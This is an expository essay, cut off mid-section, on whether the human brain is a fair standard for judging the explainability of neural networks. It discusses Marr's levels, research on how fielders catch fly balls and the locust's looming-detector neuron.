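# Explaining brains and explaining neural networks: whether the human brain is a fair standard of comparison

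## What does it mean to explain a decision, in a brain or in a network?

An artificial neural network is a computing system whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the system performs well on examples. Such networks analyse medical images, estimate the risk of a loan and produce the text of chatbots. Engineers can inspect every number and still not know why the network gave a particular output. The brain is also reputed to be hard to explain, and people who argue about whether to trust networks often compare the two.

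People usually compare networks with brains when someone complains that a network cannot explain its output, and someone else replies that a fielder in cricket or baseball cannot explain how he caught the ball. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges makes the complaint about a chatbot's poem on bees. Gyges knows that the chatbot wrote the poem because it was asked to, but has no idea exactly how the numbers inside the chatbot produced it. OBrien (2021) made the reply in a comment on a web page of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, calling the human mind "the ultimate black box" and asking whether AI should have to meet a higher standard than people. Thomson, van Stein and colleagues, who review research on explainable AI, also consider it a huge problem that human decision-making is not entirely transparent.

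This is a double-standard argument, according to which nobody should ask networks for more explanation than people can give. The full argument is as follows.

1. A person who catches a ball cannot say how he did it.
2. Nobody else can explain the catch either, scientists included.
3. Nobody can explain why a trained network gave a particular output.
4. The same kind of explanation is missing in both cases.
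5. People rely on one another's acts and decisions without that explanation.
6. The human brain is the right comparison class for a network, that is, the right thing to judge it against.

Conclusion: the lack of an explanation is no good reason to withhold trust from a network.

Experiments on people and networks bear on premises 1 to 3. Premise 4 depends on what "explain" means. Premises 5 and 6 are partly moral, since they concern what people affected by a decision may ask for.

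### What a trained network is

A network consists of units, which are small steps of arithmetic that a computer carries out. Each unit takes in several numbers (x₁, x₂ and so on), multiplies each by a weight (w₁, w₂ and so on), adds up the products together with a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the total:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 3 and 1, has the weights 0.5 and −1, and has a constant of zero. The total is 0.5. A common choice of f leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit outputs 0.5. If the second weight were −2, the total would be −0.5 and the output would be zero.

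*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) describes a network that uses this arithmetic to classify mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built it to sort the images by tissue density, because dense tissue raises the risk of cancer. The image enters as a set of numbers, which pass through 18 layers of units. Each layer works on the results of earlier ones, and the last produces a score for each of four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. The system then assigns the image to the most probable category. Classifying an image takes one pass from input to output and doesn't change the network's weights.

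Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Training typically starts from random values and feeds the network an example that comes with the right answer. A program measures how far the output is from that answer, works out for every weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves each weight slightly in the helpful direction:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

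This procedure, gradient descent, repeats many times. The mammogram network trained on 41,479 images. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, first learns by predicting the next word of a text, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts the number of predictions in the trillions. AlexNet, a well-known network that labels photographs, has over 60 million weights set this way. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told Nautilus, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, that understanding the network would require some understanding of all of those weights.

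### Neurons and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. A neuron receives chemical signals on branches called dendrites. If the signals excite it enough, it fires, sending an electrical pulse down a long fiber called the axon. The pulse causes the far end of the axon to release molecules called neurotransmitters into the narrow gap before the next cell. The junction between the two cells is called a synapse. Some signals make the receiving cell more likely to fire and others make it less likely, much as a weight in an artificial network can be positive or negative.

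The strength of a synapse can change with experience, and its likeness to a network's weights is deliberate. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that neural pathways grow stronger with use and weaker without it. Frank Rosenblatt drew on that idea for his 1958 perceptron, an early learning machine that adjusted the weight on each of its connections according to whether its predictions were right.

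Brains and artificial networks are similar but far from identical. A brain has some 100 trillion connections among cells of many types, which carry information in whether they fire and in the rate and pattern of their pulses. Slower-acting chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole regions behave over seconds or minutes. One neuron that senses stretching in a maggot has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and Quanta Magazine reports that an artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. A network's owner can also read and edit its weights, which are stored in a file, while nobody can read out the strengths of all the synapses in a living person.

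### Four meanings of "explain"

The blog post *neural networks are rather transparent* (2017) complains that people often want several things at once from an explanation. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) makes the related point that physical explanations of human behaviour, mathematical ones, and ones based on beliefs and desires are all legitimate. Four meanings of "explanation" matter for the argument about the fielder.

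If asked why he ran to his left, the fielder will answer that the ball was going there and that he wanted the batter out. This is a reason-giving explanation, which accounts for a decision by the considerations that favored it, and he can give it easily. Institutions explain their decisions in the same way. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) observes that a hiring committee reports that a candidate's references were unconvincing and never describes its members' neurons. The mammogram network outputs a category without reasons. The nearest equivalent to a reason is the feature of the image on which the category depended, and researchers can look for it with a heatmap, which marks the parts of the input that contributed most to the output. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, that shows why this feature matters. A network learned to label enemy and friendly tanks correctly,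 but it relied on the weather rather than on the tanks, because all the photographs of enemy tanks were taken on cloudy days.

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts that produce a behaviour and how they interact. For the catch, it would start with light from the ball reaching the eye and follow the signals through the visual and motor parts of the brain to the muscles. Scientists can give this outline but cannot describe what every cell does. For the network's reading of the mammogram, there is a full record of every input number, weight and sum. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that such networks are already explainable, because the weights and the arithmetic together entail the output. They think length makes an explanation harder to understand but does not stop it from being an explanation. Quanta Magazine holds that all these numbers do not add up to an explanation, since nobody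 can use them to predict how a model will respond to a new prompt. The two sides hardly disagree about the facts; they disagree about what the word "explanation" means. If a complete causal record counts as an explanation, premise 3 of the argument is plainly false, so its defender must mean the narrower claim that nobody has an account short enough for a person to follow and use.

A law can also be used to predict behaviour without knowing the parts. Hodder Education's *movement stability and measurement* explains that when a ball flies on a shallow path straight towards someone standing still, the angle at which he sees it changes at a constant rate. A fielder could use a regularity of this kind by following a control law, a rule that links what he senses at each moment to how he moves, and psychologists have tested such rules on people running for real catches. For the mammogram network,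 the available law is statistical. In testing, the network agreed with expert assessment 77% of the time across the four categories, and 87% of the time when the choice was only between dense and non-dense. A clinic can use these rates to estimate agreement over a thousand images, but they are of very little help in predicting the result for the next one. More precise laws exist for some other networks. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned from the training task alone, without looking inside the model, that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. Asked to count the letters in a list, the language model GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

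Finally, one can explain how the system came to behave as it does. The fielder practised for years, with eyes and hands shaped by evolution. The network was trained on 41,479 images through a very large number of small corrections. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people understand this part best. Students can master the fewer than 100 lines of code that define a network able to learn to recognise objects, but nobody grasps the millions of weights that training produces. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that the same holds for brains, and that the rules of learning and development may be far easier to understand than the resulting connections. Such a history explains a general ability, but not why this particular mammogram was classified as "dense". Similarly, in Gyges's example, reading the training code does not reveal which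 poem the chatbot will write.

Distinguishing these meanings narrows some disagreements. In the forum thread that Philpax (2025) opened on Gyges's essay, one commenter maintained that people understand language models about as poorly as they understand the brain, and another that "we built these things, we know exactly how they work". When challenged, the second commenter conceded that nobody can predict the output for a given input, and claimed only that people understand the algorithms involved. That is knowledge of how engineers make and run a network, whereas the first commenter was talking about what happens inside the trained network.

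### Marr's three levels

The standard way to sort such questions in cognitive science is by three levels of analysis. David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who worked on vision, proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be studied at these levels. (His earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had listed four.) In Ku and colleagues' summary, the computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

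In the catch, the problem is to get a hand to where the ball will be at the moment it arrives. More than one procedure would solve it. The fielder's brain might estimate the ball's speed and direction early on, calculate the landing point and send him there. Or it might never calculate a landing point, and instead keep adjusting his running by a control law until he and the ball meet. Either procedure could run on neurons and muscles or on a robot's camera and motors. Someone may therefore know the problem exactly, or have a perfect wiring diagram, and still not know which procedure is in use.

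Researchers also apply Marr's three levels to networks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a language model that completes sentences grammatically. At the computational level, the claim is that the model can do this. At the algorithmic level, one might claim that it first locates the subject, then identifies whether it is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. At the implementation level, one might point to the set of units that encode singular and plural. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that without some interpretation, Marr's scheme applies to a trained network only trivially. One can say that the network's representations are lists of numbers and its algorithm is the pass from input to output, which is true but uninformative. Interpretability research looks for a better description by trying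 to find out what computations the network performs.

This gives a reason to doubt premise 4. People wrote down the network's training task and can read every weight, but they don't know the procedure in between. For the catch, there are definite candidates for the procedure, but the record of the parts is very incomplete. It may be fair to say "nobody can explain it" about both, even though different knowledge is missing in each case.

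### The fielder's ignorance and the scientist's

Premise 1, about what the fielder can say, gives almost no support to premise 2, about what anybody can find out. Nobody can tell by introspection how his own kidneys filter blood, yet physiologists can explain it in detail. Zednik borrows a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Calling a catch opaque therefore requires saying to whom and when. It may be opaque to the man who made it and much less so to someone who has filmed and measured a hundred catches. In a philosophy forum, fdrake (2020) similarly argued that a person's being unaware of doing a calculation when playing catch implies very little about what his brain calculates.

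The reply often treats people's inability to explain their own decisions as evidence that those decisions cannot be explained. MIT Media Lab's *the limits of explainability* suggests that the computations behind human intuition may not even be explainable, and gives the example of an expert skier who cannot explain what she does. Her inability to explain her skill does not show that scientists cannot explain it. Boston University's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible* similarly says that humans do not understand how they make decisions, and asks how they could then figure out a network with billions of connections. The article then answers this question by reporting that the computer scientist Kate Saenko turned from human judgements to computer experiments and found that it was possible to "peek under the hood".

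The complaint against networks can also shift between two meanings. According to *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a network that cannot explain its behaviour compares badly with human beings, who routinely explain theirs. This complaint is about self-explanation, whereas Gyges's is about what researchers can discover. A network's makers might be able to explain its behaviour even if the network cannot, and both people and chatbots can explain themselves fluently but wrongly. A fair standard has to compare the fielder's own account with the network's own account, and the science of catching with the science of networks.

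Catching is also an odd example, because nobody asks a fielder to justify a catch. The complaint about networks is most pressing where people do ask for a justification, as when a bank turns down a loan. Zednik notes that different people then need different information: an engineer repairing the system needs the variables inside it, while the applicant needs to know whether, say, a low income counted against her. A human loan officer has to give her the reason, though he does not have to describe his neurons. The hiring committee example therefore supports less than the double-standard argument claims. It suggests only that a network's owner can leave the weights out of an explanation to the applicant, not that the owner can refuse to give one.

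## How do people catch a ball, and how much of it is explained?

Premise 2 of the double-standard argument is that nobody, including scientists, can explain a catch. Researchers have been working on an explanation since the late 1960s, mostly by studying the outfielder problem, which is how a baseball player far from the batter knows where to run when the ball is hit high into the air. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* lists the difficulties: the ball is far away, its image in the eye stays very small until shortly before it arrives, and the fielder has to reach the landing place in time. The professionals interviewed for Discover's *Catcher of the Fly* could not explain how they do it, so the evidence comes from geometry and experiments.

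### What the fielder sees

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out how a fly ball looks to someone about to catch it. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* (Zaal, Bongers and colleagues, 2012) explains his result for a ball that comes straight towards the fielder, which many people believe is the hardest kind to catch.

Suppose that the ball starts at the height of the fielder's eyes, that there is no air resistance, and that the fielder is standing where the ball will come back down to eye height. The ball leaves with upward speed u and horizontal speed v, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds its height above eye level is

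height = ut − gt²/2

The ball returns to eye level at time T = 2u/g. Replacing u with gT/2 gives

height = (gt/2)(T − t)

At that moment the ball has T − t seconds left to travel, so its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). Let α be the angle between his line of sight and the horizontal. The tangent of α is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance, and T − t cancels:

tan α = (gt/2)(T − t) ÷ v(T − t) = gt/(2v)

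Along the ball's line of flight, then, the tangent rises at a constant rate from launch to catch only for someone standing at the landing point. If g is 10 m/s² and the ball is launched with an upward speed of 20 m/s and a horizontal speed of 10 m/s, it stays up for 4 seconds and travels 40 metres. The tangent of α is then as follows.

| Time | Height of ball | Standing at the landing point | Standing 10 m too far back | Standing 10 m too close | Starting 10 m too far back, running forward at 2.5 m/s |
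|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 1.0 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 1.5 | 0.75 | ball overhead | 1.2 |

For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent grows by 0.5 every second. For someone too far back, it decelerates, growing by 0.375, then about 0.29, then 0.08. For someone too close, it accelerates until the ball is directly overhead.

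The last column covers a fielder who starts in the wrong place and runs at exactly the speed needed to reach the landing point on time. He and the ball approach each other at 12.5 m/s, so the tangent is gt divided by 2 × 12.5, which again rises at a constant rate, now 0.4 per second.

A fielder can use this to control how he runs. If the tangent is decelerating, he should run forward faster, and if it is accelerating, he should run backward faster. Once it rises steadily, he can keep his speed. He doesn't need to estimate the ball's speed, its distance or its landing point. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. The tangent corresponds to the height of the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen in front of the fielder, and he runs to cancel any acceleration of that image.

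The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has popularised a simpler rule, which is to run so that the angle of gaze stays constant (quoted in Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016, *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*). McLeod, Reed and Dienes (2001), in *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory*, accept that a fielder who kept the angle constant would meet the ball, but say that to intercept it efficiently, the angle must increase during the flight.

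According to Zaal and colleagues, air resistance cuts the distance a baseball flies by about half, and the ball's path is no longer the parabola that Chapman's derivation assumed. Even so, Dienes and McLeod (1993) showed in *How to Catch a Cricket Ball* that a fielder who follows the control law, keeping the acceleration of the tangent at zero, will generally intercept the ball whatever the drag.

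### Rival accounts of the run

Chapman showed that the law would work, but not that people use it. The more obvious idea is that the fielder's brain predicts the ball's landing point by simulating its flight. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes a strong version, in which players look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at top speed and wait. Such players would not need to watch the ball while running.

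In 1995 Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser proposed another optical rule, the linear optical trajectory, which also covers balls that go to one side. It uses a second angle, β, the horizontal angle between the fielder's directions to the batter and to the spot on the ground below the ball. McBeath and his colleagues observed that the ratio of tan α to tan β stayed roughly constant for most of the flight. To the fielder, the ball's image then seems to climb in a straight line. They proposed that he runs to keep the line straight, going forward if it bends down and backward if it bends up. The rule's advantage over optical acceleration cancellation was that it fixed the fielder's direction as well as his speed.

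All three accounts can bring a fielder to the ball along similar paths, so filming successful catches does little to distinguish them. But McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed skilled fielders running forward or backward for balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away, and found that they ran at a speed that kept the acceleration of the tangent at zero. The fielders were still running when they reached the landing place, just as the ball arrived, whereas a player who knew the landing point in advance could have sprinted there and waited. Zaal and colleagues add that fielders run differently to the same spot when the ball takes a higher or lower path to it, which also suggests that they do not begin with a destination.

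### Tests that separate the accounts

In 2001 McLeod, Reed and Dienes compared the two optical rules at the point where they imply different movements. They projected about 50 tennis balls from a height of 14.75 metres to each of six amateur players, five cricketers and a soccer goalkeeper, and analysed 165 successful catches. For samples of 88 catches, they calculated which direction each rule predicted, using only what the player had seen before setting off forward or backward. Optical acceleration cancellation predicted the right direction for 81 of the 88 catches. The linear optical trajectory did so for 51, compared with about 44 expected by chance.

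The linear rule did worse than the total suggests. Its cue pointed forward on nearly every catch, so it matched all 44 forward runs but only 7 of the 44 backward ones. The players also saw angles of up to 80° for α and 71° for β, compared with 40° and 8° for McBeath's fielders. The pattern that inspired the linear rule may therefore hold only over a narrow range of catches. In *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use*, McLeod, Reed and Dienes later found the same fault in data that Shaffer and McBeath had published to support the rule.

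McBeath's group had also cited the slightly curved paths that fielders run. McLeod and colleagues offered a simpler reason for the curve. Their players set off left or right about 220 milliseconds before they moved forward or backward, and this difference alone would bend the path. They admitted that optical acceleration cancellation did not explain why a player chooses one path among the many that would satisfy it. McLeod, Reed and Dienes set out the next version in *The Generalised Optic Acceleration Cancellation theory of catching*. It added a separate rule for sideways movement, which is that the fielder also controls how fast he has to turn to keep his eyes on the ball.

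Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight. If a ball suddenly started to drop faster than gravity allows, a fielder running to a landing point he had already worked out would keep going towards it. One using optical acceleration cancellation would see the tangent of the ball's elevation angle decelerate and would run forward. Brown University (2010) reports that eight baseball and four softball players took part, wearing head-mounted displays and running freely in a space 40 feet square. They adjusted their running to cancel the optical acceleration, as the rule predicts. This is better evidence than showing that the rule fits ordinary catches, because the experimenters altered what the players saw.

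Brouwer, Brenner and Smeets objected to the rule in 2002, arguing that fielders start running before they could have detected any optical acceleration. They measured how much a moving dot must speed up before people notice, and calculated that the ball's image had accelerated that much in only 48% of trials by the time real fielders set off. Zaal and colleagues repeated the calculation with air resistance, which makes the acceleration noticeable sooner, and the figure rose to 78%, or 88% with a slightly lower threshold from another study. They also ran an experiment which indicated that people do not judge acceleration by the ratio of speeds that Brouwer's calculation relied on. These findings answer the objection but leave researchers unsure which feature of the moving image the visual system picks up.

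Balls that fool good players give the rule some further support. In *Paradoxical pop-ups*, McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) studied very high balls whose spin bends their path into loops or sharp turns near the top. An ordinary fly ball keeps losing horizontal speed, but these regain it on the way down, and even professionals sometimes approach them awkwardly. They suggest that the fielder's optical strategy is misleading on such flights. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite the study as confirmation that fielders maintain optical acceleration cancellation even for pop-ups. McBeath's part in both papers is notable because he helped to originate the rival rule.

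### Knowing when a ball is out of reach

A fielder also has to recognise a ball that he cannot catch, so that he can prepare to take it on the bounce. Optical acceleration cancellation is poorly suited to this. A ball 1 metre up and 1 metre away appears at 45°, as does one 10 metres up and 10 metres away, so a fielder can tell from the tangent that he must speed up, but not by how much. He could discover that a ball was out of reach only if he ran at full speed and the tangent still did not rise at a steady rate.

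Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, tested whether people discover it that way. A machine 20 metres away fired tennis balls towards six people with long experience of ball sports, though not of baseball. Some balls would land within their reach and others beyond it. The participants had to catch as many as they could and call "no" when they realised they couldn't reach a ball.

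The researchers analysed 218 of these calls. On average, participants were moving at 46.4% of their top speed when they called, and some were standing still. Participants had exceeded 90% of their top speed before calling in only two cases. The calls came an average of 1.42 seconds after launch, and nobody called "no" for a ball they went on to catch.

Fielders must therefore have information that the control law does not provide, perhaps an estimate of where and when the ball will land, which they compare with how fast they can run. Postma and colleagues did not identify this information, and they assumed that the balls fielders judged uncatchable were out of reach. The finding is also compatible with people using one method to judge whether they can catch a ball and another to steer their running.

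### Does the brain use gravity?

Optical acceleration cancellation needs no knowledge of gravity, while a prediction of the landing point does. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, used this difference to revive the predictive account. In their model the fielder estimates how long the ball will stay in the air and where it will come down, and updates both estimates as he runs. At launch, the estimate of flight time is

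flight time = 2 × (s/θ) × (rate at which α is rising) ÷ g

where s is the ball's real diameter and θ is the angle that its image takes up in the eye. The ratio s/θ gives the distance of the ball. Multiplying the distance by the rate at which the gaze is rising gives the ball's upward speed, and doubling that speed and dividing by g gives the flight time. For the ball in the table, the distance is 40 metres and α at first rises at 0.5 radians per second. The upward speed is therefore 20 m/s and the flight time 4 seconds.

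Suppose that gravity is really 11 m/s² but the fielder's brain assumes 10. He will expect the ball to land after 4 seconds, but it will land after about 3.6. He will also expect it to travel farther than it does, so he will hold back when he should run forward. A fielder who follows the optical rule would run forward, because stronger gravity pulls the ball's image down, which is his cue to do so.

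Aguado and López-Moliner created this situation in virtual reality. Eleven people provided usable data, from ten blocks of 90 trials each. The ball started 40 metres away and came down 3 metres from the participant's starting position, under gravity that was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. It disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, and the participants pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height.

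Stronger gravity made the participants' paths bend further away from the ball, as the predictive model implies. The optical model reproduced the curved paths but not the way they changed with gravity, and giving it extra adjustable parameters did not help. The predictive model fitted best when it assumed a blend of 19% Earth's gravity and 81% displayed gravity. The participants therefore seem to have judged gravity mostly from the display, relying fairly little on what they knew of gravity on Earth.

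This is difficult for a purely optical account to explain, but there are reasons for caution. The runs were short, the virtual ball met no air resistance, and the participants never learned whether they had caught it. The model uses the ball's size, yet changing the size by 10% barely altered the paths. Aguado and López-Moliner suggest that people could see the true size, for instance by using both eyes. They reconcile their result with that of Fink and colleagues by saying that, under ordinary gravity, their model and generalised optical acceleration cancellation predict almost identical runs.

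The idea that fielders look once, run to a spot and wait now has little support. Postma and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept watching the ball as they ran, even when it was going to fly over their heads. Researchers still disagree about whether fielders correct their run using the motion of the ball's image in the eye or a constantly revised estimate of where the ball will land.

Gravity also seems to affect the timing of the final grasp. In *Does the brain model Newton's laws?* (2001), McIntyre, Zago and colleagues studied astronauts catching balls in orbit. A ball moving "downwards" in orbit keeps a steady speed, but the astronauts at first timed their catches as if it would accelerate, as it does on Earth. Belousov and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people use an internal model of gravity to estimate when a ball will reach them.

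The orbit experiments do not refute the optical account of running. McLeod, Reed and Dienes limit their generalised theory to how the fielder gets within arm's reach of the ball. They say he follows a different strategy in the last few hundred milliseconds, when his hands move towards it. The button presses in Aguado and López-Moliner's experiment fit this division. Once the ball had vanished, the participants' timing errors matched a blend in which Earth's gravity made up about half, compared with 19% for their running. People may rely more on what they already know when they can see less.

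### Catching as an optimal decision

Belousov and colleagues approached the disagreement by asking what an ideal catcher with human limitations would do, and whether the optical rules would follow from that. Psychologists call such rules heuristics, simple procedures that work well enough without a full calculation. The ideal catcher's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent has to keep choosing actions while uncertain about the state of the world.

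Their simulated catcher has an estimate of where the ball is and how it is moving, together with a margin of error. He sees the ball most precisely when he looks straight at it, and he runs more slowly backward than forward. At each step he plans the rest of the run so as to minimise a cost, which in simplified form is

cost = a × (final distance from the ball)² + b × (final uncertainty) + c × (uncertainty along the way) + effort

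The constants a, b and c set the importance of each term. The catcher carries out only the first step of his plan, looks again, and makes a new plan. The program contains no reference to tangents or straight lines.

In one simulation, which copied the conditions of an earlier experiment by McLeod's group, the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. The tangent of α rose at a constant rate as he ran, as optical acceleration cancellation requires. The ratio of tan α to tan β was also nearly constant, as the linear optical trajectory requires, and his sideways movement fitted the generalised theory. Belousov and colleagues' explanation is that a long-range prediction from an unreliable model is little better than a guess, so a catcher who has time to watch the ball does best to keep looking and reacting.

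This weakens an inference that could be drawn from some of the earlier research, that a fielder whose tangent rises steadily is following a rule about tangents. He may instead be planning well under uncertainty and producing the steady tangent as a side effect. His reaction to a disturbed flight does not distinguish the two explanations, since a catcher who plans again at every step would also react.

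Belousov and colleagues then simulated a ball that flies over the catcher's head too fast for him to reach by running backward. The simulated catcher turns away, sprints, and looks at the ball again when he is close to the landing point. The optical rules all fail in this case, and he relies on a prediction for part of the run. This resembles a famous catch in the 1954 World Series, when Willie Mays turned his back on the ball, ran to the center field fence and caught it over his shoulder. According to Brown University's account, that catch was an exception, perhaps with some luck involved, and fielders rarely turn their backs.

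The best strategy also depends on reaction time. An outfielder has about 3 seconds and a reaction delay of about 200 milliseconds, so he has time to respond to what he sees. The catcher behind the batter often has only a fraction of a second and must move based on a prediction. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) mathematically derives a similar range of strategies for a simpler task, pursuing a target that moves across a flat surface at constant speed. The exact optimal policies range from heading straight for the target's predicted position to chasing its current one.

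This work provides limited evidence about people because its catcher is simulated. Belousov and colleagues chose the catcher's costs themselves and based his running on Usain Bolt's sprint times. A real fielder may care more about effort or less about uncertainty. In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) recommend addressing this problem with inverse models, which work backwards from a person's behaviour to the costs and uncertainties that would produce it. Until someone does this for catching, the theory shows that sensible catchers would behave roughly as fielders do, but not how any given fielder's brain produces that behaviour.

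### Which of Marr's levels the explanations reach

Catching is well explained at Marr's computational level, which concerns the problem and its ideal solution. Chapman used geometry to identify information that is sufficient for the task, and Belousov and colleagues describe their theory as a computational-level explanation. It explains why watching and reacting is a good policy for an outfielder but a bad one for the player behind the batter.

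At the algorithmic level, the two serious explanations of how people run to catch a ball are that they move so as to cancel the acceleration of its image, or that they keep updating a prediction that takes gravity into account. The two give nearly the same results in ordinary conditions. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that knowledge of gravity describes a constraint on the task. Under their model, the brain could extract the relevant acceleration from the image without storing a value for gravity.

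Premise 2 is therefore false as it stands. Given what fielders have seen of the ball, scientists can predict which way most of them will run, and how the run will change if someone alters the ball's flight. They don't need to know anything about a particular fielder's brain to do this. That is much more than nothing, though whether it amounts to understanding the catch is a further question.

Very little has been explained at the implementation level. The control law refers to α, the angle of gaze, but McLeod and colleagues say in a footnote that they mean the fielder's information about the ball's elevation, whatever combination of cues it comes from. It could come from the movements of his eyes, head and body as he follows the ball, or from the motion of the image across his retina. These cues would involve different signals in the brain, but the law is the same for all of them. The theories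 also don't identify the neurons that detect a change in the tangent's rate of rise, or explain how those neurons would adjust running speed. William Warren, who led the virtual-reality study at Brown University, could only suggest that some people catch better because they are more sensitive to visual acceleration or use it more precisely. The catching experiments measured where people ran, where they looked and when they responded, but none recorded the activity of neurons.

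## What happens in the nervous system when an animal or a person ducks?

One can make the double-standard argument about ducking as well as catching, since a person who jerks his head away from a flying stone cannot say how he did it either. But research on escape, unlike research on catching, has reached the level of neurons. Neuroscientists have identified single cells in locusts and fruit flies, and two small regions of the mouse brain, that help turn the sight of an approaching object into a jump or a dash for shelter. They have tested many of these findings by intervention (deliberately changing one part of a system to see how its behaviour changes), but the evidence about people is much weaker.

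### How an approaching object looks

The growth of an approaching object's image on the eye is known as looming. Suppose that an object comes straight at the eye at a constant speed v, and that l is half its width. When the object is t seconds from contact, its distance is vt. The angle θ that it covers in the eye is then

θ = 2 arctan(l ÷ vt)

An animal could simply respond when θ reaches a fixed threshold. Solving the equation for t gives the warning it would have:

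t = (l/v) ÷ tan(θ/2)

An object 40 cm across (l = 0.2 metres) approaching at 5 m/s has an l/v of 0.04 seconds. With a threshold of 24°, tan(θ/2) is about 0.21, so the response comes about 0.19 seconds before contact, when the object is a little under a metre away.

The animal can use this rule without estimating the object's size, speed or distance, but its warning time depends on l/v. The warning time doubles if the object is twice as wide and halves if it is twice as fast. The rule therefore works well for large, fairly slow objects, such as birds of prey, and badly for small, fast ones.

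An object's image can grow even when the object is going to miss. *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features of visual loom-selective neurons* (Zhou et al., 2022) describes how a hit differs from a miss. If an object is on a collision course, its edges spread outward in all directions from the observer's point of view. If it will pass to one side, the edges spread from the object's own centre, and opposite edges can move the same way across the eye. A good detector has to separate these cases, and ignore both objects that are moving away and motion caused by the animal's own movement.

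### A locust neuron that multiplies

A locust has a large neuron on each side of its brain, the lobula giant movement detector (LGMD), whose branches collect signals from one eye's whole field of view. Each pulse in the LGMD produces one pulse in a second neuron, the DCMD, which carries the signal to the areas that control the jumping legs. Researchers can therefore track the LGMD's activity by recording from the DCMD.

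Hatsopoulos, Gabbiani and Laurent showed locusts simulated objects that approached, receded or moved across the field of view. In *Elementary computation of object approach by wide-field visual neuron* (1995), they reported that a simple product described the neuron's responses:

firing rate is proportional to (dθ/dt) × e^(−kθ)

Here dθ/dt is how fast the image grows, and k is a constant. Faster growth raises the firing rate, while a larger image lowers it. The table applies the formula to the object in the example above, with θ in radians inside the formula and k set to 4.7.

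| Time to contact | Angle covered | Growth of the angle | Firing rate, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.6° | 4.6° per second | 18% |
| 0.5 s | 9.1° | 18° per second | 50% |
| 0.3 s | 15.2° | 50° per second | 83% |
| 0.19 s | 24° | 124° per second | 100% |
| 0.1 s | 43.6° | 395° per second | 64% |
| 0.05 s | 77.3° | 1,118° per second | 11% |

The firing rate peaks and falls again before the object arrives, so the peak can serve as a warning. It also comes at the same angle for every object. For an approach at constant speed, the geometry gives

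dθ/dt = (1 − cos θ) ÷ (l/v)

Changing the object's size or speed multiplies the firing rate by the same factor at every angle, so the peak stays at the same angle. The product is greatest where tan(θ/2) = 1/k, which doesn't depend on l or v. A neuron that follows the formula therefore detects a fixed angle without having to compare the angle with a stored number.

Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent (1999), in *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron*, found this pattern in the recordings. In each locust, firing peaked a fixed time after the object reached a particular angle. Depending on the animal, the delay was 15 to 35 milliseconds and the angle was 15° to 40°. The angle did not change with the object's size or speed. With these delays, a locust with a threshold angle of 24° would reach peak firing 0.15 to 0.17 seconds before the object in the example made contact.

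It is less obvious how a neuron could multiply. Excitation raises its voltage and inhibition lowers it, which amounts to addition and subtraction. Logarithms provide a way round this, because

(dθ/dt) × e^(−kθ) = e^(log(dθ/dt) − kθ)

The LGMD could receive excitation that grows with the logarithm of the image's speed, and inhibition that grows with the image's size. It would subtract the inhibition from the excitation, and its firing rate would rise exponentially with the resulting voltage.

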